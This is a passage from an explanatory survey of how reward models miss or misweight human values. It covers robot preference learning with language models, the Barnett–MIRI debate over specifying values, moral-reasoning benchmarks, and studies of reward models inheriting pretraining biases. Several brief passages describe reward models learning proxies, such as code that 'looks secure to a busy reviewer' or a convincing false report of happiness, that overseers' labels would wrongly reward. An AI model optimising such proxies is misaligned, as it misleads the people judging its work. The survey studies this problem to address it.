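If a robot's only feature is height and its owner demonstrates a detour round a laptop, GPT-4o receives two paths that differ mainly in their distance from the laptop. It can propose that distance as the missing feature, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) then estimates its weight.

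The researchers tested ALGAE in small grid worlds and on a simulated arm carrying a cup. In each arm test, they hid one preference from the robot, which then had to reach goals it had not seen in training. A path scores 1 if it is the best possible under the true reward and 0 if it is the worst.

| Source of the reward | Distance from laptop | Height above table | Angle of cup | Distance from person |
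|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Language model proposes all features at once, IRL fits weights | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Language model proposes features and weights | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| IRL on the full raw state | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Random path | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

IRL on the raw state, which has 97 numbers per moment, averaged 0.38, no better than choosing paths at random. ALGAE beat it by a wide margin in every column. ALGAE also clearly beat the two language-only methods for the laptop, but had no lead over them for distance from a person. When the researchers moved the person instead of the goal, ALGAE and the method with language-model weights both scored 0.53. Each figure comes from only three random seeds, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

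The language-only methods did badly mostly because GPT-4o, with no demonstration to help narrow down the candidates, listed many features irrelevant to the preference. The problem was worse on a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a room with an apple, a towel and a textbook. There the language-only reward included the robot's position relative to every object, and ALGAE's advantage widened.

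However, ALGAE can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports a 2026 test in simple grid worlds in which ALGAE scored 1.00 when the robot lacked a feature, but 0.59 when the robot had one that was too narrow. A person who wants a robot to avoid hot appliances may have a stove and a kettle in mind, and adding "distance from the stove" would not cover the kettle.

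The weakest part of the evidence is step 5. In the simulations, the loop measured how far the robot's path was from the demonstration using all the true features, including those the robot had not found yet. A robot in a home could not do this. If it compared paths using only the features on its list, a missing feature would add nothing to the distance. For example, if height were the only feature on the list, a path over the laptop and a path round it at the same height would count as identical, and the loop would stop without finding the missing feature. Peng and colleagues say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot's behaviour is right. The loop would then find only omissions that somebody notices.

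### Marking which inputs matter

In 2025, Hwang and colleagues used a language model in a different way. Their method, Masked IRL, keeps the raw state of 19 numbers and adds no named features. Instead, GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. The positions of the gripper and the laptop are relevant here, and the position of the person is not. Training then minimises

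L = L_IRL + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

where L_IRL is the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations, mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with random noise added to number j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term penalises the reward for changing when an irrelevant number changes. A demonstration that happens to pass near the person can no longer easily teach the robot to like being near people.

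The main baseline received the same instructions and demonstrations as Masked IRL but no marks. Masked IRL performed up to 15% better and needed 4.7 times less data on average to reach a similar level. On a real robot arm, where two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, the paths chosen with Masked IRL had 44.8% less regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best available path. With perfect marks instead of GPT-4o's, the reduction was 59.4%.

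The gap between those two figures comes from GPT-4o's wrong marks. Marking an irrelevant number as relevant leaves some of the learner's original ambiguity in place, but marking a relevant number as irrelevant trains the reward not to depend on something the person cares about. With clear instructions, GPT-4o found all the relevant numbers, and 79% of the numbers it marked as relevant were correct. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and only 53% of those it marked as relevant were correct.

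A second model, GPT-5, tried to clarify vague instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. This raised the share of positive marks that were correct to 71%, but the share of relevant numbers missed, 12%, did not improve. The comparison mostly helped remove distractions.

A cruder version of the method sets every number marked irrelevant to zero before the network reads it. A wrong mark can therefore make a feature inexpressible, and no later demonstration can bring it back. This version did poorly with GPT-4o's marks, especially as demonstrations accumulated. The penalty in Masked IRL is softer, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh a mistaken mark. The 2026 system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* deletes whole features that a language model judges irrelevant to the user's correction, rather than penalizing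 them, but a later correction can prompt it to add a feature again.

### Rewards written as code

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the entire reward as a Python program. They tested it in simulation and on phone apps, not on physical robots. The language model reads examples of expert and random behaviour and drafts several programs. An evolutionary search then scores each program by how well it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others, keeps the best programs, and returns the cases they got wrong to the language model, which revises the code. The researchers can also train an agent on the best program and add the agent's behaviour to the examples that should score low.

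In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, GRACE needed eight expert examples per task. The main comparison, GAIL, had 2,000. GAIL is an established method that trains a network to distinguish expert behaviour from other behaviour and uses the network's output as the reward. When a single reward had to cover many tasks, agents trained on GRACE's program succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 31% for GAIL and 95% for agents trained on the true reward.

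One of the published programs shows how a language model can add common sense to a reward. It rewards an agent for setting a timer on a phone and contains a rule that the timer is running if a "Pause" button is visible. A network trained only on a few dozen examples would have to learn that link from them, whereas the language model's training text very likely included many mentions of such buttons.

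In MuJoCo, a physics simulator for walking and hopping bodies, the state was by contrast a list of unlabelled numbers. The program for a one-legged hopper gives bonuses for negative values of "feature 0" and "feature 1", with a comment that expert states are typically negative. These bonuses reflect statistical patterns in the examples, without using what the numbers measure. The program still worked well for the hopper, where agents earned 2,143 points, compared with 2,212 under the true reward. On the humanoid, whose state has many more numbers, GRACE scored at most 5,921, while GAIL, given 200 examples, reached 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason over long arrays of numbers.

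GRACE also left features out. In a task about opening two doors, it often wrote a reward that ignored the order. In a task about sorting coloured balls into rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where they landed. The door failure happened because, for BabyAI, the researchers counted only the last moment of each expert run as a good example, and two open doors look the same whichever one the agent opened first.

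The researchers say that such mistakes are easy to fix by adding a relevant bad example, such as a run with the doors in the wrong order. This is another case of fixing the problem with more varied data, and it works once somebody knows which example to add. A person can read the program and see that it leaves out order, which is impossible with GAIL's network. But as with any written list, the reader has to be thinking of the missing consideration to notice that it's absent.

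### Would the same approach find moral features?

The robot studies support both the view that learning solves the problem of missing features and the view that it only moves the problem elsewhere. Learning from raw inputs removed the hand-written list of features, but the learned models generalised badly when trained on few demonstrations. Adding a language model helped a great deal because it supplied knowledge of human concerns that a network trained from scratch lacks.

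There is reason to expect this to carry over to moral matters, because the help came from what people have written, and people write far more about honesty, cruelty and fairness than about how high to carry a coffee cup. If GPT-4o can name "distance from the laptop" after reading rows of coordinates, it should be able to name "keeping a promise" after reading a description of someone who broke one.

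However, the robot experiments did not test anything of that kind. Peng and colleagues' prompt for the arm listed the positions of a person and a laptop, gave the height of the table, and mentioned a fragile cup at risk of slipping. The four hidden preferences concerned the laptop, the person, the table and the angle of the cup. GPT-4o was therefore choosing among a handful of candidates, most of which were already in the prompt. The instructions also limited it to visible objects and required a feature that code could calculate from positions.

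Many moral features do not fit those limits. Suppose a robot moves a laptop off a table to make room for a tray. Whether this is helpful or rude may depend on the owner's consent. A language model can name consent as a feature, but no code can calculate it from the laptop's coordinates. The robot would need another input, such as a record of the conversation, and a way to interpret it.

ALGAE's loop also needs a demonstration that differs from the robot's own plan. If the demonstrator doesn't think about a neighbour whom the robot's camera can see through the window, the camera will film the neighbour on both paths, and GPT-4o will have no difference to explain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a partial answer. Its robot asks the person about features that vary widely across demonstrations, since the person may either not care about those features or have neglected them. But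 the method needs a set of candidate features supplied in advance, and it uses a language model's estimate of what people care about to choose which ones to ask about. The robot would ask about filming the neighbour only if that were among the candidates and the language model rated it worth raising.

People's disagreements are a further difficulty. Almost everyone wants coffee kept away from laptops, so the typical opinion is a good guess at what a particular owner wants. But people differ much more about how far a care robot should respect a patient's wish to skip a meal. Peng and colleagues state that ALGAE is effective only where the language model predicts the behaviour the person wants, and they did not test cases where it predicted something else.

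The scoring in all of these experiments could also fail to detect a missing feature, because the researchers wrote down the true features before the test began. If they and the language model had overlooked the same consideration, the learned reward could still have scored a perfect 1.00.

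## Does a language model that understands human values already hold the full list?

In the robot experiments, a language model could name missing features because people had written so much about what concerns them. Some researchers go further and argue that if a good language model can already tell good outcomes from bad ones, it contains nearly everything people care about, so developers can consult it instead of trying to remember every feature themselves.

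### From a flooded room to GPT-4

Matthew Barnett made this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI. His argument has four steps.

Human values once looked very hard to specify, as two stories about missing value features illustrate. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a magical device throws her out of it. The wish specified her distance from the building but left out her health. Soares used a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The broom's objective, Soares said, "left out a bunch of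 other terms Mickey cares about".

The second step is that GPT-4 mostly doesn't behave like the broom. It gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what its users mean, even when they word their requests imprecisely. Barnett judged that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person.

Third, GPT-4 gives its judgements openly. Barnett distinguishes understanding values from specifying them. A system that understands what people want might still lie about it or stay silent. A specification is an explicit function that anyone can use to get a judgement of how good a described outcome is.

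The last step is that developers could soon ask such a model about any outcome and treat its answers as an adequate value function, meaning one about as good as a human. In a later comment, Barnett added that developers could use this function to give feedback during training instead of poor proxies. He concluded that specifying values is easier than MIRI had suggested, though the problem is not completely solved.

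Barnett says his claim is only about specification. He doesn't argue that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he treats getting a system to pursue the specified function as a separate problem. He also doesn't accuse MIRI of having believed that AI would fail to understand people. Many readers thought he was making that accusation, and a year later he wrote that his language had been too careless.

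If he is right, the mother's health and the dry floor are already in the function, even though nobody listed them. But he relied on everyday experience with GPT-4, which is good evidence that the model covers familiar considerations but much weaker evidence that it covers all of them.

### Three replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements well. He argued that the hard part is getting values into a system's preferences, and that having them in its predictions helps only a little. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine: the bearings might be a real part of the machine, but they were never the obstacle. On his account, the complexity of human values matters because all of that detail has to get into the preferences.

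Bensinger expects this to be harder than prediction because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. Poor reasoning about chemistry leads to failed predictions, and probably to failures in other subjects too, so training tends to correct it. Indifference to human welfare need not cause any wrong predictions about chemistry. He added that a system with half of human values is under no extra pressure to acquire the other half.

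Another participant objected that training corrects any behaviour developers choose to penalise. For instance, a system that learns never to lie will lose reward when people think a lie is justified, so it will learn the exception.

Each of them is partly right about reward models. Training corrects a wrong weight on a feature when the comparisons vary that feature and the labellers respond to it. If either condition fails, Bensinger's worry applies, no matter how well the model has learned everything else.

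Soares thought Barnett was testing the wrong ability. Any decent model can work out that you should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Soares said the hard part is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning they stay good when a very powerful system pursues them. Barnett asked whether ordinary people could do this. Soares said no, at least not directly or in a form that anyone could give to such a system, so matching ordinary people wouldn't be enough.

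Barnett wanted a prediction that could prove one of them wrong, so Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like the indirect proposals that researchers have since made, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they thought about it for longer. He called the test tangential, but it could show whether a model can find a consideration that its training text doesn't spell out, which agreement with today's respondents can't show.

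Yudkowsky also thought the training text would lack two features: low impact on the world, and corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction. He thought so because people don't hold these values in everyday life. A commenter answered that people do write about them. That seems right, since a model can learn a concept from a discussion of it, but the discussion doesn't determine how much a reward should depend on that concept.

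### What people say and what they would endorse

One commenter suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when you ask them what they value or what they would do. The MIRI writers meant something closer to what people would endorse after long reflection, including on arguments and ideas nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky calls his version of this coherent extrapolated volition.

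You can get the first kind of values by asking GPT-4 or a stranger. The commenter thought that getting the second kind would take moral thinking about as difficult as original science, which was well beyond GPT-4. The commenter also wasn't sure that the second definition was coherent.

Barnett accepted that a complete account of human values might need the reflective kind, but he wrote that a system built for a limited task needs much less. An AI looking for a cancer cure has to know that killing the patients doesn't count as a cure, but it doesn't need a finished moral philosophy. He regarded GPT-4 as substantial progress on that smaller problem.

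This reply is strong for most of what reward models do now. People know without long reflection that they want their laptop dry and their code secure. The reply is weaker for a system that makes decisions affecting many people over a long time, because more of those decisions depend on questions that people haven't thought through.

### Would any good learner find the same concepts?

Barnett argues from what one model could do. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) had earlier given a reason to expect the same ability in good learners generally. It begins with an imaginary computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The simulation predicts everything they do, so their values are somewhere in it, but nobody could point to them. Predictive power alone therefore doesn't produce a usable concept of human values.

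A molecular simulation of a forest contains trees but has no convenient variable for "tree". Neural networks trained to predict often do have one, such as a single neuron or a direction in activation space. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and discards the rest. For example, the exact position of a molecule in the bark makes no difference to anything a hundred metres away. Networks can't track every molecule, so they need such summaries, and different networks should arrive at similar ones.

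Wentworth thinks "human" is an abstraction of the same kind, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

Wentworth was much less confident that later training would use the model's concept of human values. Any data about what people want is a proxy, because it records the output of some data-collection process. He hoped that a learner that already had a concept of human values would find it easier to use that concept than to model the process. This requires data good enough to point towards the values but too noisy to reveal how people produced the labels. He warned that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He put the chance of success by this route at 10–20% if the simple representation exists, and at about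 10% overall.

For the company that scores code, the range of label counts that teaches the reward model to value security could be narrow. Its labellers sometimes miss security holes, and a base model might represent both "this code is secure" and "this code looks secure to a busy reviewer". The two features predict the labellers' choices about equally well when there are only a few noisy labels. With a million labels, the second predicts them better because it also predicts the labellers' mistakes, so more data would move the reward away from security.

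A participant in the discussion of Barnett's post argued that as a model gets better at representing the world, everything in it becomes easier to point to, including the wrong targets. The result depends on how easily training finds human values compared with the alternatives that fit the same data, and a better model of the world doesn't necessarily make human values easier to find relative to those alternatives.

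Wentworth has since narrowed his claim. He now says that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions, and he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are. If he is right, good learners will tend to have the features, φ, that the missing-feature problem is concerned with, and the open question is the weights, θ.

His essay *The Pointers Problem* points out that people want their friends to be happy, not merely to look happy to them. That input is therefore a fact about the world, while a reward model receives only a description of it. A model may have an excellent concept of happiness and still score a convincing false report of it as highly as actual happiness.

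### Represented, raised, weighted

Saying that a language model "has" a value can mean three different things, and people debating the question often switch between them. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her sell her elderly father's house and move him into a care home. One thing that matters is whether he agrees.

The model represents this feature if its internal state distinguishes cases where the father agrees from cases where he doesn't. Asking the model directly whether his consent matters is one rough test. The model raises the feature if it brings up his consent without being asked. A reward built from the model weights the feature if it scores an answer that checks what the father wants above an otherwise equal answer that doesn't, and the difference is about as large as people think it should be.

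Success at one of these doesn't guarantee the next. An assistant could explain consent well when asked and still produce a moving checklist that leaves out the father's wishes. A language-model judge could mention those wishes in its comments and still give the checklist full marks. Barnett's evidence is mainly about GPT-4's answers to direct questions. His proposed value function also needs the other two, because nobody will know to ask about every feature.

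### Models list more than they mention

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, come close to measuring the gap between representing a value and raising it. They used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. In the original benchmark, models wrote open-ended answers, and an automated judge checked them against the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the lists themselves for 100 dilemmas, then checked how much of the philosophers' content the models' lists included.

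| Model | Score for an open-ended answer (%) | Covered when asked for a list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The small models did almost as well as the large ones at writing lists, but much worse in open-ended answers. It seems that even a model with 3 billion parameters can list most of what a philosopher would consider, and that the larger models are mainly better at mentioning it without being asked for a list.

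The moral-list scores may be too high. An 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on them, possibly because the automated check accepts fairly generic points. The open-ended scores are probably too low. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule about how general the criteria should be, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. They also point out that a good answer doesn't have to mention every relevant consideration. So the gap is probably real, but smaller than it looks in the table.

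Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether irrelevant material distracts models from the morally relevant features of a case. They generated 1,000 short cases covering five kinds of moral concern, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, and then added an unrelated emotional story, some irrelevant details, or an old chat history. Eight models listed the relevant features of each case with and without the added material. The number of features often changed, but a score measuring how similar the lists were in overall meaning stayed above the threshold the researchers had set.

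This is encouraging because real requests contain plenty of clutter. But the method compares a model only with itself. If a model overlooks the father's consent in both the clean case and the cluttered one, it still gets a perfect score for stability. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on clean cases.

Looking inside the networks doesn't yet settle what they represent. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could read broad moral categories from a model's hidden activations with a simple linear formula. If that holds up, it matters for reward models, whose scalar head is also a linear formula. However, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that in 14 open models, the internal features that seemed to drive moral answers responded mostly to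 the word "morally" in the prompt, and much less to what the phrase was about. The attention heads that changed the moral answer also handled judgements of prudence, etiquette, beauty and evidence. Models may well use these general-purpose heads to judge moral cases, but a "moral feature" that a researcher finds in a network may only detect a word. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest models.

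### The right features with the wrong weights

The evidence on weighting is less favourable. It is also indirect, because most of it comes from chat models' verdicts rather than the scores of reward models built on them.

The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger language models come close to the overall human preferences, but in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people would spare the younger of two pedestrians and a language model does so 99% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would give youth a weight of 0.4 for people and 4.6 for the language model, about eleven times as much.

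The model would still rank outcomes as people do if every weight grew by the same factor, but not if only this one grew. If crossing legally is worth 1 point to both people and the model, people would favour an older pedestrian who crossed legally over a younger one who didn't by 0.6 points, while the model would score the younger one 3.6 points higher. The model gets this case wrong even though it has both features on its list and both weights point in the right direction.

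The weight a model gives to different values can also shift when it shouldn't. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a story's point of view, or asking for the verdict before the explanation, changed whom models blamed, although no moral evidence had been added. Small changes of wording had little effect, and most of the instability was in borderline cases. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that induced emotion shifted the ratings of seven models, with larger shifts in the smaller models, while people showed no such systematic shift.

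Zhu and Lazar cite an earlier study in which unrelated emotional material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues took their emotional stories from that study, but the lists of relevant features stayed stable in their test. The two experiments measured different things on different cases, so the comparison is loose. Still, the results fit the idea that a model can consistently identify the relevant features while the weight it gives them changes.

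*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, cites research showing that models' stated moral positions diverge from the decisions they make in practice. A developer who asks a model about its values may therefore get a better list of values than the one that shapes its verdicts.

### What most people overlook

Barnett's standard is the judgement of an ordinary person, and he defends it on the grounds that MIRI's own stories used it. The standard is fair for failures like the wish about the mother, which went wrong because it left out things the person making it would have cared about.

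Comparing a model's moral verdicts with people's can't show that its list of values is complete. Suppose someone in 1750 had built a machine whose moral verdicts matched those of the average citizen of a slave-trading country. It might have given the freedom of enslaved people almost no weight, and it would still have passed the test, because the test treated those citizens' verdicts as correct. Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They also discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. They don't think it's obvious what developers should aim for instead.

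A test of agreement can miss even a feature that ordinary people recognise if the feature rarely decides a case. If it decides one case in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no such case.

Language models have an advantage over the average person here because they also learn from minority views. People were writing against slavery in 1750, and a model trained on the text of the time could have learned the concept from them. Zhu and Lazar found some modern evidence of this breadth when they compared the lists of 11 models with the philosophers' lists, on 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points. On average, each model's list had about 5.2 considerations that the philosophers' list lacked, and the philosophers' list had about 2.3 that the model's lacked. The exact ratio may be unreliable, because GPT-5.4 helped decide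 which points counted as unique and its own lists came out best by a wide margin, and some of the unique points may be unimportant.

But a language model's broad knowledge of human values may not help if ordinary people's labels set the weights. A base model can represent the suffering of farmed fish in detail because its training data includes the work of the few people who write about it. If labellers ignore the fish when they compare two dinner plans, their choices won't train the reward model to count that suffering. To give the fish more weight, the developers would have to depart from the labellers' choices, and they would need some other reason to think the labellers were wrong.

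## Do reward models inherit their values from pretraining?

A group based mainly at Oxford has found that reward models trained on the same comparisons often value different things if they started from different language models, and that part of the difference comes from pretraining. So people's labels don't fully determine what a reward model values. The finding is the most direct evidence that learning relocates the missing-feature problem, though it is easy to read more into the experiments than they measured.

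### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 2 models have about 256,000, few enough to test every one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", supplied each token in turn as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. This method, called exhaustive token search, involves no sampling, so it finds each reward model's actual highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

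The study tested ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each built on Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3. One developer had trained reward models on both families with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's went mostly to fragments of program code.

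Across all ten models, the evidence that the base model affected token rankings was suggestive but weak. Pairs of models with the same base ranked tokens more similarly, but so did pairs close together on the leaderboard. In a regression that included both factors, the coefficient was 0.69 for leaderboard position and only 0.05 for the base model.

The researchers also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For the question about the worst thing ever, this held in eight of the ten models even after they controlled for how positive or negative each word was. A word's frequency helps predict text but has little to do with its value, so they suspected that the base model was influencing the reward.

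### Freedom and love

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up on the anecdote about love and freedom by testing the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They sorted the answers using a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of concern, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love", "family" and "friendship".

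When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This reversal rules out the explanation that one family gives certain words higher scores whatever the question.

The groups differed but overlapped a lot, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43 (the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread). If the rankings follow bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

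The top of the ranking matters most in practice, because training pushes a chatbot towards high-scoring answers. For Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words, which concern relationships, and none were agency words, which concern individual achievement. Even the Llama-based models, the "freedom" family, averaged more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33) in their top ten.

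The researchers repeated the exercise with a dictionary of five moral concerns. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction for both questions, so they may reflect a general tendency to score those words highly rather than a view about what is good.

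### The difference between two models as a reward

To find out where the tilt came from, Christian and colleagues measured the probability that two base models, a small Llama and a small Gemma, gave to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer. The same split, including the reversal for negative questions, appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests, and the versions that had only been pretrained.

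They then used a piece of mathematics that treats any difference between two language models as a reward. When developers train a model against a reward, they usually penalise it for drifting far from where it began. The ideal result of that training has a simple form:

π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, β sets the balance between the reward and the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows with its reward.

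The formula also works backwards. Given two models, π₁ and π₂, one can solve for the reward that would have turned the first into the second:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Nobody trained Gemma into Llama, but this implicit reward describes what such training would have had to favour.

The raw log-ratio can give its largest score to a stray symbol that neither model is at all likely to produce, because one tiny probability can still be a thousand times larger than another. The invented numbers below illustrate this. The researchers fixed the problem by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

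| Answer | Probability, model 1 | Probability, model 2 | Log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 | +0.35 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Stray symbol | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | +6.91 | +0.0000035 |

As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. When the prompt format matched the one used in training, those ten words had the ten highest weighted scores.

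For the real pair, with Gemma as model 1 and Llama as model 2, the weighted score ranked "Freedom" first among about 85,500 shared tokens and "Love" second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. The researchers then compared Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size rather than shrinking, as one might have hoped.

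The ranking also shows that single tokens are rough evidence. The tokens that favoured Llama included "Friend" and "Har". If "Har" is the start of "Harmony", as it may well be, both tokens belong with communion.

### Training on identical comparisons

Public reward models differ in data, settings and developers as well as in their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and kept everything else the same for both, including the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss and the learning rate. Some runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the public Skywork collection, and others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on it.

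In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two bases was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Scores for individual words moved as one would hope if both models were learning from the same people. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

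The researchers found that the gap between the finished Llama and Gemma models was smaller with more data, and that the choice of data collection made little difference. They estimate that mitigating the gap took 100,000 comparisons or more, but this figure is approximate because it rests on a handful of training runs and two small base models.

Two results suggest that 100,000 comparisons are not enough in general. A third set of reward models, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. The gap didn't narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened, and it remained after 106,000 comparisons.

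The other result comes from public reward models that a different group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The Llama and Gemma versions still differed strikingly. However, their design includes a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues point out that it might also preserve the base model's leanings. The original "love" and "freedom" pair had the same design, so the most quotable example in this literature may exaggerate how much of those leanings remain after ordinary training.

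The researchers' own runs could also overstate how much reward models inherit from pretraining. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights. Training all the weights might have moved the reward models further from their base models.

Nobody has yet traced how reward models inherit these leanings, but one possible mechanism resembles the example of security and tidy comments, where gradient descent gave more weight to the feature that varied more. Few people have to choose between an answer about freedom and an answer about love, so the data probably contain little evidence about that trade-off. If Llama and Gemma encode the two ideas with different strengths, training them on the same labels would produce different rewards.

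### Other traces of the base model

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found similar persistence in a study of tact in chat models. In the test, somebody asks an expert how their cake tasted. The expert privately rates it from one to five stars and must choose among eight remarks, such as "not amazing". A statistical model that psychologists developed for human politeness uses many such choices to estimate how much weight the speaker puts on being informative, on being kind, and on appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

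The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on two sets of feedback with two training methods, which gave eight combinations. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen models remained more focused on information than Llama models throughout, and the two families did not converge on most measures. Under one of the training methods, however, the balance that speakers wanted to project ended up about the same for every combination of model family and feedback.

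In the Oxford token searches, Qwen was the base that most favoured words about relationships, yet here it generally put less weight on kindness than Llama did. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used Qwen models of different sizes, and one tested reward models while the other tested chat models. But they do suggest that the words a reward model scores highest are a poor guide to how much weight a chatbot from the same family puts on kindness.

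The base model also seems to influence how reward models score full-length answers. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), an updated version of the leaderboard's test, reward models rank text written by their own base model, or by its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. This tendency remained after the analysis separated the models by training data.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that among 24 models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more. This correlation disappeared among models with the same base family. They concluded that base family predicts stereotype avoidance better than benchmark score does.

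Their results on gender, however, suggest that the base model doesn't decide everything. One test swaps "he" for "she" in otherwise identical sentences about people at work, so an unbiased model should favour each about half the time. Although three of the models they studied closely are built on Llama 3 or 3.1, their preferences differed. One scored the male version higher in about 73% of pairs, another in about 53%, and the third showed practically no preference. The 73% also fell to about 61% when the researchers added an explicit instruction to the prompt, so some of these leanings depend on the prompt.

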